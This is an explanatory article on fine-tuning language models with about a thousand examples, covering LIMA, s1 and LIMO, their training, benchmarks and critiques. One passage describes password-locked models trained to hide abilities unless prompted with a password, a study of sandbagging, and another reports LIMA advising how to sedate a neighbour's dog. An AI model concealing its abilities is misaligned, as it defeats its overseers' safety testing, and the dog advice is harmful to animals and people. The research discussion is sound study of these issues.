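# Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples to unlock abilities a language model already has

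## Fine-tuning, latent ability and the tests used to measure them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers usually build one in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of raw text. The result is a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on example prompts paired with the responses they want, so that it learns to predict those responses token by token. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training favours those that people or automatic checks score highly.

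SFT datasets were always far smaller than pretraining corpora, but in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the practice of the time as instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and good responses to them) on datasets of several million examples. Alpaca, which they used as a comparison, had 52,000. Ye, Huang and colleagues note in *LIMO* (2025) that tens or hundreds of thousands of examples were normal for mathematics and programming.

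A thousand examples is very little compared with those figures. LIMA used 1,000 to get a base model to follow instructions. LIMO used 817 to get a model to reason at length about competition mathematics, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 for much the same purpose. The LIMA training set comes to about 750,000 tokens. Ye and colleagues put the pretraining data of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, at 1.8 trillion tokens, more than two million times as much. The small size of the fine-tuning dataset doesn't by itself show that the ability was already in the model and that fine-tuning only brought it out, though that may well be true.

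### The fine-tuning loss

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. In words: for each token of the response, take the probability the model gave it, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens, take the logarithm, add these up and flip the sign. Training then changes $\theta$ in small steps so that the average of $L$ over the dataset falls. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, give this as the standard objective.

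The loss is usually summed over the response tokens only, with the prompt serving as context. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes the usual method, which multiplies each token's loss term by 1 if the token belongs to the response and by 0 if it belongs to the prompt. Some work skips this masking. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics and computed the loss over all training tokens, using the same objective as in pretraining.

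Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "Paris.", and count the response as three tokens: the word, the full stop, and a special token that ends the response. Suppose the base model gives these probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss, with natural logarithms, is

$$-(\ln 0.2 + \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.1) \approx 1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 4.60$$

If fine-tuning raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.32. The numbers are invented, but the largest term in the loss before fine-tuning is for stopping after the answer, which has nothing to do with geography. The 0.2 for "Paris" may not mean that the model had the capital wrong either. The model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is", and only 0.2 after the bare question because so many other things can follow a question. A fall in the loss looks the same whether the model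 has learned a fact or learned that an answer belongs in this spot.

An epoch is one full pass of training over the dataset. Developers often train for many epochs when the dataset is small; LIMA was trained for 15. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters for 100 epochs on the same problems. Its loss on unseen problems soon showed overfitting, but the share of those problems it solved on the first attempt kept rising more or less throughout. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell sharply, because the model had become overconfident and its answers less varied. Loss on held-out text is therefore a poor guide to how well a fine-tuned model performs, and different measures of performance can move in opposite directions.

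### Why a base model may not answer

A base model continues text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traces some of the faults of GPT-3 (2020) to its training, which taught it to predict the next word. Fortune (2022) gives an example: a user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more requests of the same sort. This is a reasonable continuation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that pretraining text may contain lists of questions, where one question follows another. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), base models usually fail by repeating the question, inventing extra ones, adding background to it, or giving a rambling or unhelpful answer.

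Instruction tuning trains a model on text that puts one label before the user's words and another before the model's, with an answer always following the question. After enough examples, the labels alone make an answer the likely continuation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* claims that, in essence, nothing else about the model changes. The paper offers this as an intuition, without measuring it, and a good deal of later research effectively tests it. Some support comes from evidence that training isn't always necessary. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that putting a simple template around the instruction was enough to consistently get responses from base models.

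Test scores can therefore understate what a model is able to do. A program that checks a model's output for the number 42 gives no credit for a page of further questions, even if the model would have produced 42 under a slightly different prompt. Format can also greatly lower the score when the model does answer. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their 6-billion-parameter model to write out a solution before the final answer, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned the same model to give the final answer straight away, it solved 5.2%. Someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated what the starting model (the model to which fine-tuning is applied) could be made to do.

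### Latent ability and elicitation

A latent ability is something a model could do after a small change in training or prompting but does not do when simply asked. Elicitation is any procedure that makes a model show an ability it already has. Much of the vocabulary comes from safety testing, where missing an ability means underestimating a risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and picking the best of several responses, but not fine-tuning. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes fine-tuning and bases the right amount of elicitation effort on how much a motivated bad actor would put in.

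The definition's weakness is the word "small". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that a model's performance can always be raised further, so there is no clear point at which elicitation should stop. With enough examples, fine-tuning teaches the model new abilities. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models on 100 billion tokens, mostly of Python. A 12-billion-parameter model went from solving none of their programming problems to solving 28.8%. They were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained language model gave no better final result than starting without one, though training converged faster. It would be odd to call this elicitation, since the pretrained model's existing abilities made little difference to the final result.

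At the other extreme, some models are known to have had the ability before the fine-tuning meant to unlock it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough for full recovery, and fine-tuning on one locked ability could release others. A handful of examples can therefore unlock an existing ability, but this doesn't show that every model that improves after a handful of examples already had the ability. Ordinarily, nobody has deliberately hidden an ability in the model, so there is no password with which to check whether it was there.

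The question is harder when a model is trained on reasoning. In a long chain of thought, a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, trying approaches, checking its steps and backtracking. A reasoning trace is one recorded chain of thought used as a training example. The loss is the same as before, but the response now consists of the reasoning followed by the answer, and nearly all of its tokens are reasoning.

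Few people want to write thousands of words of working for each problem, so the traces often come from another model. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model is called distillation. In *TinyGSM* (2023), the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote school mathematics problems and solutions in the form of short Python programs. Fine-tuning on these raised the score of a student with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2% on a standard test. A Google Gemini model wrote the traces in s1.

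Distillation makes any claim about latent ability harder to establish, because a teacher's text may contain methods that the student never had. Yu and colleagues hold that training on long reasoning paths makes a model internalise "genuine problem-solving mechanics". Perhaps it does, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, because it also rewards the student for copying the teacher's phrasing. Only experiments can distinguish this copying from learned mechanics.

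### The tests and how to read a score

Most of the reasoning results come from a few tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, taken from the test set of the larger MATH dataset. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted more training data, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set and kept the other 500 for testing. By early 2025, the best models had little room left to improve on MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 97.3% for DeepSeek's R1.

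GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

GSM8K, the school mathematics set of Cobbe and colleagues, has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Its history also shows the risk of extrapolation. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%. Two years later *TinyGSM* passed 80% with small models trained on synthetic data and a second model that chose among candidate answers.

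Following instructions is harder to grade. In a preference vote, a person or a model sees one prompt and two responses from different models, and picks the better response or calls a tie. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, object that human votes are slow, costly and hard to reproduce, and that the quality of a model's votes depends on the quality of the model. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It gives strict and loose scores for both single instructions and whole prompts. The loose check ignores things like an opening "Sure, here it is". On the strict check in late 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. IFEval checks the form of a response and not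 its quality or accuracy, so a dull or false essay can pass if it is the right length.

For problems with a definite answer, the usual score is pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt. It is a special case of pass@k, the share solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $n$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging over problems:

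$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For $k=1$ the bracket reduces to $c/n$, the proportion of attempts that are correct.

Pass@1 can mean one attempt or an average over several, and the choice matters on a small test. In s1, Muennighoff and colleagues let the model answer once, always taking the most probable token. In LIMO, Ye and colleagues average 16 attempts with some randomness on tests of fewer than 50 problems. Both groups fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For that model before fine-tuning, s1 reports 26.7% on AIME 2024, or eight of the 30 problems, while LIMO reports 16.5%, an average of about five. This ten-point gap can't come from either group's training data, because the model had not yet been trained on it.

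Giving a model more attempts can also reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. Chen and colleagues found that their code model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. But more attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely, particularly when the answer is a short number.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of small datasets tend to run together three claims:

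1. A small dataset is enough for good behaviour.
2. A small dataset is enough for the best attainable score.
3. The ability was there before fine-tuning.

A decent score or a fair share of preference votes is enough to support the claim about good behaviour. Supporting the claim about the best attainable score requires showing that the same starting model gains nothing from training on more examples of similar quality. Muennighoff and colleagues don't make this claim. A rival model fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples beat theirs, and they call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match it. Evidence that the ability was already there has to come from the starting model, for example from what it does with a better prompt or over many attempts.

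None of the three implies the others. A model might behave well after 1,000 examples and still improve with 100,000. A few good traces might be enough to teach it an ability it did not have before. A small dataset can also fail to bring out an ability the model does have. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable where good demonstrations are lacking, which could happen once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write its examples.

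## Instruction following from 1,000 examples: LIMA

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested an idea about where a language model's abilities come from. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no reinforcement learning. They named the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment", and asked people to compare its answers with those of the leading commercial assistants of the time.

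### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues propose the superficial alignment hypothesis: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In their view, alignment, which here means getting a model to respond as a helpful assistant would, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The formats are the many kinds of text in the pretraining data, one of which is a person answering someone's question. If alignment is mostly about style, they reason, a fairly small set of examples could be enough to tune a pretrained model.

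LIMA cites *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) for the corollary. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, T5, in four sizes from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 12 tasks, with between 32 and 2,048 examples. On trivia questions answered from memory, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than two points, while moving up to the next larger model roughly doubled it. Adding examples helped more on tasks with a restricted set of answers. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the same increase in examples raised the 800-million-parameter model's score from 65.0% to 85.4%.

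Kirstain and colleagues also put the same questions in different formats. Extra examples raised the largest model's score from 64.2 to 75.4 when the questions came with multiple-choice options, but only from 14.7 to 17.5 when they didn't. Their explanation is that a few examples can teach a model to eliminate wrong options. A model asked for the capital of Micronesia can rule out Rome and Tokyo if it is given four options, but without them it has to know that the answer is Palikir.

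This supports only part of the corollary. It is decent evidence that a couple of thousand examples put little new knowledge into a model. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) similarly reports that newer models' accuracy on questions answered from memory peaked at 240 fine-tuning examples and often fell after that. But performance on most of the tasks in the T5 experiments kept improving as the number of examples increased, so those experiments don't show that a small set is enough.

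### The dataset

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary and the responses to share the consistent style of a helpful assistant. Three-quarters of the examples came from online communities.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
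| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, and the researchers sampled so that the busiest sites wouldn't dominate. From each site they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. It also stripped links and images but left lists and code.

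For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, LIMA samples a category and then an article within it, using the title as the prompt and the body as the response. It replaces the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". The most popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so LIMA uses 150 stories and poems picked by hand from the site. It also takes one example from each of 50 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

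The researchers wrote the last 200 prompts and responses themselves. Many of these responses acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that improved results in early trials. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered them with full or partial refusals that included an explanation.

The number of examples gives a slightly misleading picture of what the model learned from. Going by the average lengths, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but about half of the response tokens, and the researchers' own answers supplied about a tenth. (The true share of wikiHow is a little lower, because training cut off texts at 2,048 tokens.)

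### Training and the perplexity puzzle

Most of the training followed normal practice. Zhou and colleagues added a new token to mark the end of each turn, so that the model could learn when to stop without interference from the meaning the existing end-of-text token had acquired in pretraining. They trained for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or about 31 parameter updates per epoch. They then used 50 held-out prompts to help them choose by hand a copy saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, rather than the final version. The version of LIMA that people judged had therefore gone through roughly 160 to 310 updates.

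Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoint by hand because perplexity, the usual automatic guide, did not track the quality of the model's answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, $\exp(L(\theta)/T)$. A perplexity of 5 means that the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Rising perplexity on held-out text normally means that the model is overfitting and training should stop. On 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, perplexity rose as training went on, while ChatGPT, acting as grader, gave the model's answers increasingly high marks. They saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of data.

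LIMA doesn't explain this, but there is a plausible reason. Perplexity depends on how well the model predicts somebody else's answer, and a question usually has many good answers. Suppose half of all writers open with one word and half with another, and both are equally good. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word, or a perplexity of 2. Fine-tuning on a uniform style might shift the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The average loss would then be 1.52 and the perplexity about 4.6, because half of the writers use the word that now has a probability of only 0.05. The model's own answers would be no worse, because both opening words are good. They may well be better, because the same sharpening makes stray tokens rarer.

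*ClimateGPT* (2024) reports the same pattern in models trained to answer questions about climate change. Perplexity on held-out examples fell and then rose, while scores on automatic benchmarks kept improving. The way ChatGPT grades answers therefore probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

### What people thought of the answers

Of the 300 test prompts, 70 came from Reddit's r/AskReddit, and a second group of the researchers wrote the other 230. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had significant contact before writing their prompts, so the test prompts are probably more like the training prompts than outsiders' prompts would be. Crowd workers chose the better of two responses, or called a tie when neither was significantly better.

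People judged LIMA's response as good as or better than the rival's in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of LLaMA 65B that the researchers had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The rival responses date from April 2023, so the models compared are now several generations old.

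Using GPT-4 as the judge gave similar results, and GPT-4 rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time. Agreement was 78% between GPT-4 and the crowd workers and 82% among the crowd workers, with half a point given when only one of the two judges called a tie.

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half as excellent and found that all but six met the requirements of the prompt. Forty-three of the prompts had a format similar to something in the training data, such as a letter or a request for advice. To see how LIMA did on unfamiliar formats, they added 13 more prompts to the remaining seven. Of these 20 answers, nine were excellent, seven passed and four failed. Twenty answers are far too few to tell a failure rate of 20% from the 12% in the main sample, but LIMA clearly handled most of the unfamiliar prompts. It wrote a stand-up routine in the style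 of George Carlin, though its training examples included no comedy routines. When a user asked it to order a pizza, it explained how to order one, but gave a placeholder instead of a web address.

LIMA did less well on safety. With 13 refusals in its training data, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested a sedating allergy medicine and explained how to give it.

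### Diversity, quality and quantity

To test which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on different datasets with the same settings. They drew five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples each time because training was less stable with 1,000. It seems that the smaller model needed somewhat more data and that 1,000 is not a special number.

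LIMA tested the effect of prompt diversity by comparing a model fine-tuned on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with one fine-tuned on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. Its more varied prompts could explain this, but the two sites differ in other ways too (wikiHow's responses are more than three times as long), and the paper concedes that such differences may have affected the result.

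The test of quality is cleaner, because both datasets came from Stack Exchange. Without the filters, the grade fell by half a point.

To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly doubled the filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the original amount, but the grades didn't improve. They conclude that adding data does little unless the prompts also become more varied.

However, the scale ChatGPT used to grade the answers doesn't include accuracy. On this scale, a 4 is relevant, clear, complete and detailed, and a 5 is insightful but badly organised. To earn a 6, an answer must break up its information with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model that learned more facts from 16 times as much data might get no credit for them. The flat line therefore shows that the answers stopped improving in form and apparent helpfulness, but the model may still have been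 learning.

### Thirty dialogues and six structured answers

One of LIMA's smaller experiments gives evidence of latent conversational ability. Each of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples has one prompt and one response, so the model was not fine-tuned on multi-turn conversation. In ten live conversations, it could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges.

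Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 edited from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. They held ten more conversations using the same prompts. Failures dropped from 15 out of 42 turns to 1 out of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

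The second experiment, in an appendix, tested whether the model could write answers with a required structure. An early version of LIMA often failed to follow such requirements. When asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named elements, it wrote an executive summary and left out most of what the user had asked for. The researchers added six training examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with three set headings. The retrained model produced a marketing plan with every element in order, though none of its training examples was a marketing plan.

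The model probably already knew how to hold a conversation and what goes into a marketing budget, since 30 dialogues and six documents seem too few to teach either from nothing. Still, the conversations were few, the researchers did the grading, and the appendix relies on "a few questions" but shows only two. The dialogue effect is large enough to make up for some of this, but the marketing plan is closer to an anecdote.

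### Ties and missing benchmarks

Critics attacked the evaluation almost at once. One of the sharper critiques, the LessWrong forum post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, calls the paper misleading. One of its main complaints is about ties. "Equal or preferred in 43% of cases" sounds like near parity with GPT-4, but in most of those cases the crowd worker thought neither answer was *significantly* better. The post splits the votes up as follows and estimates how they would have gone without ties.

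| LIMA against | LIMA better (%) | Neither (%) | Rival better (%) | LIMA better, no ties allowed (estimate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 64 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 54 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 45 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 29 |

The estimate assumes that preferences follow a bell curve and that people call a tie when their preference falls near the middle. The raw votes support the same conclusion without those assumptions. Counted the same way, GPT-4 was equal or preferred to LIMA in 82% of cases. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 is also uncertain. If each prompt got one vote, LIMA won about 132 and lost about 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large by chance roughly one time in twelve.

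The post's other main complaint is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks at all, whether for general knowledge, truthfulness or common sense. They also gave the 30 sensitive prompts only to LIMA, so nobody can say whether 80% was good or bad for the time. In the comments, one reader replied that people's judgements may be more informative than most benchmarks, which can leak into training data and are often badly designed, and that GPT-4 was the best model available and therefore a very hard comparison. This is fair as far as it goes. It does mean that losing to GPT-4 is no disgrace, but a crowd worker with a few minutes to spare is not much of a check on facts. (Other researchers have since run benchmarks on models trained with LIMA's data.)

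The LessWrong post also argues that the hypothesis is probably false, because a small set of good examples can never rule out a model that behaves well until something triggers harmful behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that the hypothesis was never about ruling anything out. The disagreement is over what "sufficiently" means in the corollary, which Zhou and colleagues do not define. Eighty per cent safe might be enough for a demonstration but is far too low for a product.

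### Style without substance

The more serious worry is that raters reward the wrong thing. In the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model's ratings can far exceed its ability. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of people's conversations with ChatGPT, 200 times as much text as LIMA's dataset. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

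But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than the base models, no matter how much fine-tuning data they had. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the drop may be due to chatty answers failing the test's exact-match requirement, but the fine-tuning certainly added no knowledge.

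The models had picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned one up to 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked about two methods of reinforcement learning and got an overview, a list of differences and a summary, in ChatGPT's format but completely wrong. Crowd workers without special knowledge or much time can miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, so its agreement with the crowd workers in the LIMA study is less reassuring than it looks.

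Later studies also suggest that judges reward style. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that both people and language models favour longer answers, with GPT-4 showing the strongest preference and expert annotators the weakest. It also found that language models catch factual errors only some of the time. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had language models score answers separately on correctness, completeness, style and other criteria, and found that their overall verdict correlated perfectly with the style score.

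Apart from response length, the comparison with Alpaca is the best controlled in the LIMA study, because both models started from LLaMA 65B. LIMA's training responses are much longer than Alpaca's, and a model learns to match their length along with everything else. Some of LIMA's advantage over Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples, may simply come from giving longer responses.

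### Did the careful curation matter?

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the role of length. Using only length to select examples, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's data in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, also preferred it. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so the judges' bias toward long answers can't explain the result.

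This finding counts against the view that LIMA worked because people had carefully chosen and written its examples, because GPT-3.5 had given most of the long Alpaca examples a middling 3.5 out of 5. But it supports the broader claim that little data is enough. In 425 human judgements, the model trained on the 1,000 longest examples beat the one trained on all 52,000 with a win rate of 71.0%, and Zhao and colleagues had told the judges to ignore length. Because the small dataset is a subset of the large one, this is a cleaner test than the original comparison between LIMA and Alpaca.

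Even so, rankings of small datasets can change with the training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, trained Llama 2 7B on the same two sets of 1,000 examples under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs. The long Alpaca examples gave better results under some combinations and LIMA under others. At the best settings they found, the Alpaca examples were arguably still better.

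Moon and colleagues also found that 15 epochs gave much better models than three, although most of the studies they surveyed had used three. With 1,000 examples and a common batch size of 128, three epochs amount to about two dozen updates. Many studies of small datasets may therefore have compared models that had barely started training. Researchers still use LIMA's data as the standard small dataset, as in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), which also uses Alpaca and the much larger Tülu-v2.

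### What the results still show

The objections cast more doubt on LIMA's ranking against other assistants than on the hypothesis. If fine-tuning mainly teaches format, it should improve a model's style and leave its knowledge unchanged, which is what Gudibande and colleagues observed. They also agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities, and describe fine-tuning as a light way of training the model to use what it knows.

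A few hundred updates on 1,000 examples turned a model that continues text into one that usually answers in the form the user asked for, and raters' bias towards style can't explain that change. Simple prompting gets some of the same behaviour from a base model without fine-tuning, which makes it even more likely that the ability was already there.

The evidence that 1,000 examples are as good as any larger number is much weaker. It comes from one source of data, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a grader that wasn't told to check facts. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that LIMA matches a finished product, and they warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response. They tested it on advice, recipes, letters and stories, where people mostly want a fluent answer in the right format. Competition mathematics is a harder case because a well-formatted answer scores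 nothing if the number is wrong.

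## Long reasoning from about 1,000 examples: s1 and LIMO

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers and scores higher when it can write more. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish its method, and other developers tried to reproduce it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached similar performance in January 2025 with R1, using reinforcement learning on millions of samples over several training stages.

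Within weeks, two groups reported achieving much of the same result with SFT alone, using about as many examples as LIMA. Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, released s1. Ye and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released LIMO, whose subtitle, "Less is More for Reasoning", echoes LIMA's.

### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest method for producing strong reasoning. They began by collecting 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Two mathematics collections supplied more than 70% of them, but the pool also included olympiad science, programming problems, law school admission questions and 999 crossword puzzles. They added two small sets of their own, one of 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability and one of 23 brain-teasers of the sort trading firms use in job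 interviews.

The s1 team sent each question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and recorded the model's reasoning trace and solution. They removed duplicates and questions that overlapped with the tests, then cut the pool down in four steps.

| Step | Rule | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 59,029 |
| API errors | Drop questions where a call to a model's API failed | 54,116 |
| Formatting | Drop questions with faults such as references to missing images | 51,581 |
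| Difficulty | Drop questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models can solve | 24,496 |
| Diversity | Sample across fields, favouring long traces | 1,000 |

The difficulty step removed more than half of the remaining questions. Two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters tried each question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked their answers against the reference solution. The larger model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the researchers would then fine-tune, so this step kept only questions that the starting model had got wrong.

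For the last step, Claude sorted the questions by field, using a classification from the American Mathematical Society that also covers some of the sciences. The researchers then picked a field at random, drew one question from it, and repeated this until they had 1,000. Within a field, each question was half as likely to be drawn as the one with the next longer trace, so the question with the longest trace had about a 50% chance of being drawn first. They used trace length as a sign of difficulty, assuming that harder problems need more thinking.

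But Muennighoff and colleagues took 384 of the 1,000 examples directly from sources they considered high in quality: AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and MATH questions with correct traces of more than 5,600 tokens. None of these questions is in the final tests, but they come from the same three families as the tests, so more than a third of the training set is similar in kind to the test questions. It's also unclear whether the starting model had failed all 384, because according to the main text they came from the 51,581 questions, but according to the appendix they came from the 24,496.

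The random draws filled the other 616 places from about 50 fields, roughly a dozen per field. The draws strongly favoured longer traces, so most of these examples must be among the longest in their field.

Many of the traces are wrong. When Claude 3.7 graded the final set, it judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. The researchers left the others in because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning and didn't need every answer to be right. If all 384 of the directly chosen examples were correct, only about a quarter of the remaining 616 were. (This is a rough estimate, since a different version of Claude graded the earlier steps.)

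### Training s1

The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as LIMA's. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for five epochs in batches of 16, for a total of 315 parameter updates. They computed the loss only on the traces and solutions, not on the questions, and used special markers to separate the reasoning from the answer.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. This is very little compute, but it covers only the final run. It excludes generating 59,000 traces with Gemini and running two Qwen models on tens of thousands of questions to find the hard ones.

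The s1 researchers kept every training example complete. In a separate test, they limited examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of them, often before the answer. The resulting model averaged 20,721 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem and scored 30.0%. With complete examples, the average fell to 6,984 tokens and the score rose to 50.0%. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on few traces that reach an answer doesn't learn to finish. So s1 also learned from its examples when to stop thinking, much as LIMA had to learn when to end its turn.

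### What s1 scored

| Test | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | Extra questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 7 of 30 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 43 of 500 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 15 of 198 |

These scores are for s1 without budget forcing, a technique that makes a model reason for longer or cuts its reasoning short. The AIME score nearly doubled. The gain on MATH500 looks smaller because the starting model had less room to improve, but the error rate fell by more than half, from 16.0% to 7.4%.

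With budget forcing, the three scores were 56.7%, 93.0% and 59.6%. The s1 paper claims in its abstract that the model beats o1-preview, an early release of o1, by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics. This is a relative gain. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a difference of 12.1 percentage points, which is 27% of 44.6. That is between three and four of the test's 30 problems. The 27% figure is easy to misread because the same abstract then describes an improvement "from 50% to 57%", which is in percentage points.

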